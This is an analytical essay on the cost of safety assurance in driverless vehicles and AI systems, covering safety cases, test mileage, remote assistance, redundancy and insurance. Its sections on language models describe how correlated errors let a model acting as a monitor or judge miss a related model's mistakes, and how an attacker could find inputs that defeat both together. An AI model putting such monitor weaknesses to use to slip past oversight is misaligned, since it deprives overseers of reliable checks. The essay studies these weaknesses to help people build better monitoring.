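To justify removing the driver, a developer writes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer starts with one broad claim, such as "this truck is acceptably safe without a driver between Dallas and Houston", and divides it into smaller claims until a test, calculation or record can support each one. In its safety case, Aurora argues that the truck drives well when everything works, stays safe when something breaks, and withstands misuse and attack. Aurora also argues that it learns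 from problems and manages safety responsibly.

A developer might show how far away the truck's sensors can detect a dust storm, how quickly the truck slows, and where it can stop. A developer that excludes snow can leave out the evidence about driving in it. The developer still has to show that the vehicle will recognise snow and stop, but this is a much smaller task.

Restricting where and when a vehicle operates can greatly reduce the number of tests. Suppose a developer tests every combination of 20 road layouts, six kinds of weather and five speed ranges 100 times each. That takes 60,000 tests. With five layouts, two kinds of weather and three speed ranges, it takes 3,000. Most of these tests would be simulations, so the cost of testing may fall by a smaller proportion than the number of tests.

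A lower speed limit can also reduce the range that sensors need, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, a car needs about 84 metres to stop from 65 miles per hour and 12.5 metres from 25. Aurora's new lidar, which measures distance with laser light, has a range of one kilometre and gives a truck at highway speed about 34 seconds to react.

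Sensors have become cheaper even as driverless vehicles have begun operating in more places and conditions. Aurora expects its second-generation equipment to cost less than half as much as the first, although its trucks now cover more routes and worse weather. Waymo's sixth-generation design, presented in 2024, has 13 cameras and four lidars, down from 29 cameras and five lidars, and still has six radars. Better engineering and larger orders explain these reductions more easily than restricted operating areas do.

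### How many miles would prove it

A company could skip the detailed argument and simply drive until the record spoke for itself. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far it would have to go. People in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car had the same death rate, its chance of driving n miles without a death would be e^(−rate × n). To show with 95% confidence that the car does at least as well as people, a company has to drive far enough for that chance to fall to 5%:

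miles without a death = −ln(0.05) / rate ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 per 100 million) ≈ 275 million

Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers would take about 275 million miles without a death. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) puts this at more than 12 years for 100 cars driving day and night. If a safety driver adds $2 to the cost of each mile, the drivers alone would cost $550 million. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, the company would need about 5 billion miles for even a 50% chance of demonstrating an improvement at the same confidence level. RAND's Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before release.

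Restricting the area does not reduce the number of test miles required, because that number depends on the death rate, not the number of streets. If human drivers have half as many deaths per mile on the chosen streets as they do nationally, the requirement rises to 550 million miles. A restricted area therefore saves money on engineering tests but not on statistical proof of safety.

Companies have responded partly by measuring events more common than deaths. Waymo told Markey that its first 127 million miles without a driver had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused only about 1.4 deaths over that distance, too few to show much about deaths alone, but serious injuries are common enough to compare. This is Waymo's own analysis. Waymo drove most of those miles on city streets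 before it opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, so the result does not apply to freeways.

Companies also combine driving with other evidence, such as simulations, closed-course tests and records of how parts fail. A reply to Kalra and Paddock in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, makes a similar point. Nobody would put a car on the road without already having some reason to trust it, so the useful calculation is how much the driving adds to that trust.

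Suppose engineers are 90% sure that their car causes a tenth as many deaths per mile as human drivers do, and think there is a 10% chance that it causes twice as many. They would be 95% sure of the lower rate after about 36 million miles without a death. If they were only 50% sure at the start, they would need 142 million. The safety case can therefore replace a lot of driving, but only if the initial confidence is justified. Strong claims remain hard to prove, according to the same discussion.

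### Labour cost per mile

Once cars operate without a driver, the remaining driving labour comes from remote assistants, who respond to the cars' requests for help. Waymo reported in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 vehicles that drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. That is one assistant for about 43 vehicles, but many of the vehicles are parked or charging at any moment, so miles are a better measure. Four million miles a week, divided by 168 hours and 70 assistants, is about 340 miles for each hour an assistant works.

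The labour cost is

labour cost per mile = hourly cost of one person / miles covered per person-hour

The table assumes that every worker costs $30 an hour and that a taxi in service averages 15 miles an hour, including waits. It also assumes ten miles of driving per ride, including the miles between passengers, as in Waymo's figures.

| Arrangement | Miles per person-hour | Labour cost per mile | Labour cost per ride |
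|---|---|---|---|
| One driver in each car | 15 | $2.00 | $20.00 |
| One remote worker per 3 cars in service | 45 | $0.67 | $6.67 |
| One remote worker per 10 cars in service | 150 | $0.20 | $2.00 |
| Waymo's ratio in February 2026 | 340 | $0.09 | $0.88 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few cars assigned to each remote worker. Going from one car per worker to ten saves $1.80 a mile, and increasing that to Waymo's ratio saves another 11 cents. Doubling Waymo's remote staff would add only 9 cents a mile, so a company has little financial reason to understaff this team.

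At Waymo's average of about 69,000 miles per vehicle a year, removing the driver saves roughly $133,000 per vehicle. Wages for other staff offset some of this saving. Waymo describes its remote assistants as a small part of a workforce that also includes mechanics, cleaners, depot staff and the drivers who test its software. A taxi company with human drivers also has to clean and repair its cars, so only the staff Waymo needs beyond what such a company needs reduce the saving. At the driver's wage, it would take about 6,400 additional full-time workers, or just over two per car, to offset the whole saving.

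This comparison uses the supervised baseline. Alphabet reports Waymo's results together with those of several smaller businesses, so outsiders cannot calculate Waymo's cost per mile.

### How much the remote staff do

The low ratio suggests that the cars need little help, but it does not show how little. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies the senator questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. This escalation rate is the main number a buyer or regulator would want. If answering a request takes 30 seconds, an assistant can handle at most 120 an hour, so Waymo's cars could need at most one answer every 2.8 miles on average. The true rate is probably much lower because assistants also have idle time, but it cannot be calculated from the staffing figures.

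Waymo says that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before a remote assistant answers. The assistant can, for example, suggest a path around an obstacle, and the car decides whether to take it. The median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines, who make up about half the staff. These delays would be a serious problem for someone steering the car, but they matter less for advice, as long as the car can reject advice that is wrong or out of date.

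A driverless car does not always reject incorrect guidance from a remote assistant. Markey's report cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. The car and the assistant should each have been able to catch the other's mistake, but neither did.

Many requests can also arrive at once. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars sent requests for confirmation at many of the dark traffic lights across the city. Some blocked traffic while they waited. A company that staffs for the average hour will be short of people in such an emergency. Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available taxis if necessary. This protects safety but provides fewer rides when demand may be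 high.

Tesla gives its remote staff more control. They may take over a car that has stopped or nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, although Tesla calls this a last resort. Remote driving can save the cost of sending someone to collect a stranded car, but it makes connection quality more important, and a company that relied on it often would need more staff.

### Expensive sensors or a wide area

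Waymo combined expensive sensors with small service areas and removed the driver early. Tesla chose a much wider area and cheap sensors, using cameras without lidar. Its Full Self-Driving system works on most roads, but customers must supervise it constantly. They act as unpaid safety drivers, which gives Tesla a great deal of data at little labour cost.

The difference in vehicle cost may be large, though the public figures are old. In 2021, John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said a fully equipped car cost no more than a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class, which sold for well over $100,000 at the time. In 2024, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company's planned Cybercab would cost less than $30,000.

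Suppose the expensive sensors cost $100,000 more per car. If they allow a company to remove the driver, the $133,000 annual saving in labour covers the extra cost in about nine months. The cheap sensors are therefore the better choice for a given car only if they delay driverless service by less than nine months. An operator that used only cameras and still needed a person on board would save $100,000 once but keep paying $133,000 a year in labour.

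Tesla began its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with employees on board as safety monitors. By August 2026, the fleet there appeared to run without them, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) gives Tesla's figure of one million unsupervised miles by 3 September, up from 380,000 in late July. That increase is roughly 100,000 miles a week, compared with Waymo's four million a week in February.

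Tesla's robotaxi fleet in Austin is still small. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles*, found only eight cars active there over seven days in September. Tesla also restricts its driverless taxis to geofenced areas. Lambert's *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (2026) describes a larger service area in Houston with 34 cars to cover it. Tesla's wider operating domain applies only when a customer supervises.

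A million miles of driving provides almost no evidence about the death rate. Even with no deaths, the record would be statistically compatible with a rate up to 275 times that of human drivers. Waymo's record is far stronger, and its use of remote assistants shows that the labour saving is real. But Waymo also started years earlier and spent heavily, so the comparison cannot show that sensors or small operating areas caused the difference.

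Tesla's approach could still turn out cheaper. A 14-month delay on 50 cars would cost about $8 million in labour, while saving $100,000 on each of 100,000 future cars would be worth $10 billion. The outcome depends on whether cameras alone can support a safety case across a large area, and Tesla has not yet driven far enough without monitors to show whether they can.

### Trucks on fixed routes

A truck driver's pay is spread over more miles than a taxi driver's, so removing the driver saves less per mile. CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026) reports that Aurora aims to charge over $2 a mile when it supplies the truck and insurance, and over $0.85 when a customer buys the truck and subscribes to the automated driver. *Aurora Innovation Hits 250K Incident-Free Miles, Eyes 200 Trucks*, from the investment site Rallies, compares the lower price with about $1.00 a mile for a human driver.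 At those prices a customer saves 15 cents a mile, or about $34,000 a year on a truck that drives 225,000 miles, before paying for the extra equipment.

A driverless truck can also keep going when a human driver would have to rest. Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* describes a route of more than 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix, which one driver cannot legally complete without a long break. Aurora expects to more than double the distance each truck covers. If a truck has $50,000 a year in costs that depend on time, such as parking and financing, driving 225,000 miles a year instead of 100,000 cuts those costs from 50 cents a mile to 22 cents. That 28-cent saving is nearly twice the saving on the driver.

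However, Aurora's trucks long carried a person as well as the automated driver. The company started commercial driverless service in May 2025. A couple of weeks later, the truck maker Paccar asked for observers to return to the cabs, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*. If an observer costs as much as a driver, the total rises from $0.85 to $1.85 a mile, well above the cost of a driver alone. Aurora was satisfied with its safety case, and Texas law allowed the service, but Paccar still had a veto. Paccar said in July 2026 that it did not yet plan to take drivers out of its trucks.

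Aurora avoided this problem by moving to a different truck. Aurora (2025) said the company would haul freight without an observer only after completing a safety case for the new vehicle, and Aurora (2026) announced the launch of its second-generation system on the new truck in July. The company plans to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. It was still far from covering its costs in the first quarter of the year, when it earned $1 million in revenue and spent $6 million on providing the service and another $195 million on research and development.

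The next table compares the three companies. Aurora counts miles with a passive observer on board as driverless, and most of its miles up to April 2026 were of this kind.

| | Waymo | Tesla | Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted area | Parts of 15 US cities | Parts of Austin, Houston and other cities | Individual highway routes |
| Main sensors | Cameras, lidar, radar | Cameras | Cameras, lidar, radar |
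| Miles counted as driverless | Over 127 million (February 2026) | Over 1 million (September 2026) | Over 370,000 (April 2026) |
| Vehicles per remote assistant on duty | About 43 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Remote driving | None in normal service | Up to 10 miles per hour, as a last resort | None |

### The price of a small area

Each new city or route adds to the fixed cost of assurance. Suppose it costs $20 million to map a city, test the cars there and build depots, and that each driverless mile then saves $1 after all other costs. The company must drive 20 million miles to break even. At Waymo's annual mileage per car, 300 cars would take about a year, while 34 cars, the number Tesla had in Houston, would take over eight. Tesla says its cars depend less on detailed maps, which would lower the cost of opening a city, but a small fleet would still spread that cost over few miles.

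Validation also uses vehicles that could be earning money. Aurora had ten driverless trucks in December 2025, then reduced that fleet in early 2026 to free capacity for validating new routes and preparing its next trucks.

A restricted service also loses trips that begin or end outside its boundary, and the company may have to move empty cars within it. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses state data to show that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, but that its cars had no passenger for nearly half their miles. If half the miles are empty, the cost per passenger mile is twice the cost per mile driven. The data do not show how many of the empty miles result from the boundary, and taxis with human drivers also travel empty between customers.

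### Suspensions and recalls

A serious incident can take every car in a fleet out of service at once, because they all run the same software. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Because it had misjudged what had happened, it then tried to pull over, a maneuver meant to limit the danger, and dragged her about 20 feet, making her injuries worse. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding information about the crash. Cruise then stopped driverless service across the country, and General Motors ended its funding for the taxi business in December 2024.

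Waymo's latest problems arose after it expanded its operating area to include freeways. The California DMV barred its cars from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, and that it had halted them in California once before in 2026. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the restriction will last until the company corrects the faults.

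A boundary on a map was not enough to keep the cars out of these closures. The freeway was inside the geofence, so the cars had to recognise from signs and cones that part of the freeway was temporarily closed. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past signs announcing closed ramps.

The restricted operating area limited the commercial damage because the DMV could remove freeways from Waymo's permit and leave its city service running. Cruise, by contrast, lost its entire driverless business. The freeway ban is still expensive for Waymo in lost fares. Focal News' *California DMV Suspends Waymo Freeway Service, Citing 'Imminent Hazard'* (2026) reports that the ban also blocks trips to San Francisco's airport. Waymo averaged about 51,000 rides a day in California in September, so if one ride in ten depends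 on a freeway, the ban affects about 5,100 rides a day.

Waymo then issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes and the other hand signals from police. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo had finished updating the cars for hand signals two weeks before it filed that recall, but was still working on a remedy for closed lanes.

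A software recall costs little because no car has to visit a garage, but the company still has to prove that the new version works. In late 2025, Waymo released an update to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations that federal investigators are now examining happened after that update.

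## Two cheap parts in place of one expensive part

Redundancy might reduce the distance driverless cars must drive to prove a very low death rate, whereas keeping them in a small area does not. If a car has two separate systems for detecting obstacles and either one can apply the brakes, the car fails to brake only when both miss the same obstacle. Neither system then has to be excellent, so two ordinary ones may cost less to build and test than a single excellent one.

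Engineers call each of these systems a channel. Suppose that each channel fails in one hour out of 10,000, and that the failures are independent, so a failure in one channel does not make a failure in the other any more likely. The chance that both fail in the same hour is

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

As with deaths per mile, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is no higher than p takes about 3/p hours of testing without a failure. Testing the whole system directly would take 300 million hours, while testing each channel takes 30,000, or about 37,000 to be 95% sure of both channels at once. At $20 per test hour, testing the whole system would cost $6 billion, and testing the two channels would cost about $1.5 million.

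But the second channel adds a cost to every car. At $1,000 per car, the extra hardware would use up the $6 billion after six million cars. In practice, no manufacturer would pay for 300 million hours of testing, so the realistic alternative to redundancy is often to keep a driver in the car.

Letting either channel brake also roughly doubles the number of false alarms. Adding a third channel solves this problem, because the car can then be designed to brake only when at least two of the three detect something. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, give an illustrative example with a camera, a lidar and a radar. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians. Their estimated miss rates are higher, at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002, because even a sensor with no recorded misses may occasionally fail. If the misses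 are independent, at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian about once in 91,000 encounters. Reaching that estimate by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters, a hundred times as many.

### Redundancy in the car industry

ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of car electronics, lets manufacturers use this reasoning. It grades safety requirements from A to D, and level D demands the strictest development process. Under a rule called decomposition, a manufacturer can meet one level D requirement with two level B parts if the parts are sufficiently independent. If a level D part cost $10 million to develop and a level B part cost $3 million, using two level B parts would save $3 million, even after a $1 million study of their independence.

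The rule works better for faults, such as a broken circuit or a programming mistake, than for the limits of a sensor. As Werling and colleagues point out, the standard calls for developers to fix every error they find, but no camera system detects every pedestrian even when nothing is broken. Their framework, which BMW used for its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, requires redundant channels to keep their original integrity level, so redundancy reduces the test data needed but does not relax the development process.

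Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has relied more heavily on redundancy. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, calculated that validation without redundancy would take more than a billion hours of driving. They proposed using three subsystems, any two of which may fail together up to c times as often as they would if they were independent. If each subsystem fails with probability p, a majority vote fails with probability at most 3cp². If each subsystem fails once per 100,000 hours, this bound stays below one failure per billion hours only if c is no more than about 3.

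Mobileye later built two channels, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Each channel produces its own picture of the surroundings, whereas many driverless cars combine all their sensor data into one. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes a separate test fleet for each channel and an expected cut in validation from millions of hours to tens of thousands. That cut depends on the channels missing objects independently, because Mobileye multiplies their miss rates to calculate the chance of missing a critical object. Mobileye also sells the camera channel for driver assistance, which spreads its development cost over more cars.

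A vote works for a yes-or-no decision such as braking, but three systems can give three different answers about where the lane is. Mobileye therefore uses what it calls Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The primary system proposes a path, the guardian checks it, and the car follows the fallback's path if the guardian rejects the primary's. These three systems are the component, check and fallback of run-time assurance. The car takes a wrong path only if at least two of them fail, for example when the guardian accepts a bad path from the primary. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* (Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz) gives one failure per 1,000 hours as an example of a small failure rate for a single system. At that rate, the combination fails about three times per million hours if failures are independent.

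Mobileye no longer treats a low failure rate as enough. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) says that a developer must also eliminate unreasonable risks and be open about which risks it considers unreasonable. Redundancy lowers the cost of only part of this safety case.

### When failures share a cause

Heavy rain, a faulty power supply or an error in a shared map can disable both channels at once. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated ...*, give the chance that two equally reliable channels fail together as approximately

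joint failure rate = ρ × p + p²

Here p is each channel's failure rate and ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the fraction of one channel's failures that share a cause with the other's. If that fraction is 1%, two channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours fail together about once in a million hours, a hundred times more often than if their failures were independent.

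The table shows how much better each channel would have to be to make up for the correlation.

| Failures with a common cause | Joint failures if each channel fails once in 10,000 hours | Channel failure rate needed for one joint failure in 100 million hours | Test hours per channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Once in 100 million hours | Once in 10,000 hours | 30,000 |
| 1% | Once in 1 million hours | Once in 1 million hours | 3 million |
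| 10% | Once in 100,000 hours | Once in 10 million hours | 30 million |
| 60% | Once in 17,000 hours | Once in 60 million hours | 180 million |

Once the channels share more than half their failures, testing them separately takes longer than testing the pair directly. When they share 60%, the two separate tests take a total of 360 million hours, compared with 300 million for testing the complete system.

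Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that, under their most favourable assumptions, proving directly that a car's AI perception is much safer than a human driver would require labelling 1.5 trillion test images, at a cost of about €1.2 trillion. Two independent channels would need 52 million images, or about €40 million at the same price per image. A correlation of only 1% between the channels would raise this to 37 billion images and nearly €29 billion.

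Testing is not a cheap way to solve the problem either. To show that two channels fail together less than once in 100 million hours, without assuming independence, a company has to run both for about 300 million hours, which is the test it wanted to avoid. Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same result for measuring the correlation itself. At NASA, Butler and Finelli drew a similar conclusion about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, and they considered subjective arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it. A company could support the weaker claim that less than 1% of one channel's failures are shared by collecting about 300 failures of that channel, none of them shared, which would take 3 million hours.

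### Programs by different authors

Software engineers once hoped to get independent failures by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. Supporters argued that each version could then be less reliable, and that the savings on validation would pay for the extra versions. One supporter suggested buying the programs by mail order from hobbyists.

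This approach assumes that the parts fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption for software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million more. Of the 27 versions, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more versions failed together. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

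Students who had never met made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases at limited precision. Others forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the faults affected more than one program. Supporters of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper had claimed only that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

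AI coding agents remove the old objection to the cost of extra versions by making them cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million further tests, at least two programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. Even among pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the faulty programs drew a circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

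Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a majority vote, across all 17,296 possible groups of three. If the failures had been independent, the average for a majority vote would have been below one. A developer who can run three small programs for almost nothing should probably do so, but cannot decide how little to test each one by multiplying their failure rates. Testing more candidates might work as well, since 27 of the 48 programs never failed.

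### Language models with the same wrong answers

Developers also combine language models, hoping the models will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | HELM leaderboard |
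|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 points more often on HELM. Sharing an architecture, or basic network design, added about 8 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this similarity may come from the questions, because certain wrong options are tempting and answer keys contain mistakes. A larger share of the best models' remaining "errors" would be on questions where the key is wrong.

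*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger agreement on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote made about 65% more errors and needed 15 answers instead of one. Weak models account for some of that gap, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so when the vote was wrong, a model with the correct answer had usually been outvoted.

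Similar errors also make models unreliable judges of each other. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the rest. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because shared mistakes counted as correct. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without a key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, against 41% for the small Qwen).

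Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable, though they did not establish why. If the trend continues, a developer who upgrades both the working model and its monitor will see fewer errors overall, but the monitor may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

### A cheap model watched by its relative

Suppose a cheap model answers four-option questions, and a second model from the same family checks it by answering them too. The system accepts an answer when the two agree and sends the question to an expensive fallback when they differ. Each model is wrong on 10% of questions. The table compares independent mistakes with related ones. In the related case, we assume that the models' mistakes have a correlation of 0.5 and that when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time, the rate Kim and colleagues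 found on HELM.

| | Independent mistakes | Related mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 1% | 5.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0.3% | 3.3% |
| Questions sent to the fallback | 18.7% | 11.2% |

The related monitor lets through ten times as many errors, but it makes the system look cheaper because it escalates fewer questions. As in cascades, a question that is hard for one model is often hard for the other, so the two disagree less. A developer who tracks only the escalation rate would see this as an improvement. If the fallback costs 10 cents, the related monitor saves about 0.75 cents per question. But it also accepts about three more wrong answers per 100 questions, so the saving disappears once a wrong answer costs more than about 25 cents.

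The developer can find the problem by testing the monitor on mistakes the cheap model actually makes. Kim and colleagues recommend doing this separately for each pair of model and judge, using questions with known answers. Collecting 300 mistakes from a model that is wrong 10% of the time takes about 3,000 labelled questions, or $1,500 at 50 cents each. If the model is wrong once in 1,000 questions, it takes 300,000 questions and $150,000. This test covers only accidental failures, because an attacker can look for inputs that make both parts fail together.

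### Making the failures less alike

One remedy is to train the two channels on different data. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small image-recognition networks and measured the correlation between their errors. It was about 0.71 for handwritten letters and 0.74 for photographs when both networks had the same training data, and about 0.58 and 0.65 when they had separate data. Separate data also lowered average accuracy from 91% to 90% on letters and from 72% to 66% on photographs. Even the lower correlations are too high for testing two channels separately to save anything. Developers of language models would also struggle to find separate data, since most of them train on much of the same public text. Buying the monitor from another company is easier, but the 2 to 7 points that Kim and colleagues measured suggest a modest benefit.

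There is less evidence that changing only the architecture helps. It made almost no difference in the image experiments, and Goel and colleagues found that switching to Mamba, an alternative to the usual language model design, may not be enough to make errors more diverse. A developer would have to maintain two kinds of model for an uncertain gain. Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks specifically to make different mistakes. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse.

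Giving the channels different information worked better. When the networks received views of three-dimensional digits from different directions, their errors became less correlated, though still not independent. A camera and a radar differ more than two views of the same digit do, so Mobileye's channels may do better than the networks in these toy examples. However, a second set of sensors adds to the cost of every car.

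For a language model, the nearest equivalent is a probe. In Anthropic's tests, the mistakes of a probe and a classifier overlapped less than those of two classifiers. A probe costs almost nothing to run, but it requires new labels for each model and access to the model's activations.

A rule-based check needs no training. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a driverless car whose AI perception has a separate fallback built from fixed, predictable rules. Engineers have to write and maintain these rules, which can cover only what the engineers can state exactly. But the rules don't have to be very good to beat a related model. In the four-option example, the related monitor missed a third of the cheap model's errors, so rules that caught 70% of them would be safer. They would also save the cost of running the second model on every question.

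## What insurers, regulators and competitors do to the saving

The savings described so far are reductions in a developer's own spending on computing, hardware and labour. Insurance premiums, audit fees and competition can add to those savings or cancel them. For example, a monitor that halves harmful errors does not lower the insurance premium if the insurer bases it on the company's revenue.

### Fewer claims against driverless taxis

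Waymo's taxis provide the best evidence that automation can reduce insured losses. Waymo (2024) describes a study with Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, covering 25.3 million driverless miles. The study compared liability claims against Waymo with Swiss Re's data on human drivers, which include over 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. People file liability claims against whoever they think caused a crash, so the claims are a rough measure of crashes that were the car's fault.

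| | Claims against Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% |

The study is based on only two injury claims. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 72% to 99%, and even the low end is large. Waymo helped produce the study, but it has less control over other people's claims than over its own crash reports. The study predates Waymo's public freeway service. Waymo has since driven several times as far, so a repeat could be much more precise.

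Lower losses save far less than not paying a driver. If a property claim costs $6,000 on average and an injury claim $25,000, human drivers would cause losses of about 4.4 cents a mile and Waymo's cars about 0.4 cents. The difference would be about $2,800 a year per car, compared with about $133,000 saved on labour. The study measured claims, not premiums, so it does not show whether Waymo pays less for insurance.

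Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026) reports that Lemonade charges about 50% less per mile when Tesla's Full Self-Driving system is on, starting in Arizona and then Oregon. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Tesla gives Lemonade access to vehicle data, which Lemonade's pricing models use to distinguish automated miles from manual ones.

Lemonade justifies its 50% discount with Tesla's own figure of seven times fewer major collisions. The discount may be less cautious than it looks beside the 86% fall in collision losses which that figure implies, because part of a premium covers things the software can't prevent, such as theft and hail, and drivers may use the system mostly on easy roads. Drivers also have to supervise the system, so the discount is for software and a person together and provides no evidence about the cost of insuring a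 car with nobody at the wheel.

The insurance discount probably won't pay for the software. A driver who pays 10 cents a mile for insurance and uses the system for 6,000 miles a year would save $300. If the system cost $100 a month, the saving would cover a quarter of its price.

### Insurance for AI agents

For AI agents, assurance has so far done more to help companies get insurance than to make it cheaper. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up in San Francisco, certifies an agent before insuring it. Its tests include thousands of simulated attacks, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often require customers to take certain steps to get certified. The German reinsurer Munich Re instead agrees on a target accuracy or error rate with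 the customer and pays if the model does worse.

Other insurers look less closely at the system. The chief executive of Testudo, which sells cover for generative AI, told Ross (2026) that it can quote a price within an hour based on the model provider, the use and the type of business. That leaves little time to test a customer's monitor. Many technology companies buy a standard policy with an AI clause added, priced on revenue, staff numbers, sector and past claims.

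To offer a fair discount for a monitor, an insurer would have to know how a test score relates to the number of claims, how much those claims cost, and how they add up across its customers. Joerg Proeve, an insurance consultant writing in Insurance Thought Leadership, has seen no public demonstration of this. There is also no public evidence that certified agents have fewer claims. AIUC both evaluates and insures agents, so its evaluations are not independent, although it would lose money if agents it certified caused expensive accidents.

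Removing human review could even raise premiums. In *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, Snape (2026) reports a warning from the insurance broker Lockton that insurers may price autonomous transactions differently as human safeguards become less effective. A company that saves $100,000 a year on reviewers would keep only half of that if its premium rose by $50,000. The Casualty Actuarial Society notes that it can be hard to reconstruct what an agent did and why, which makes the risk hard to price. Even a monitor that blocks nothing could help an insurer price the risk by logging each decision, which might limit the increase.

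### Why lower risk may barely change the premium

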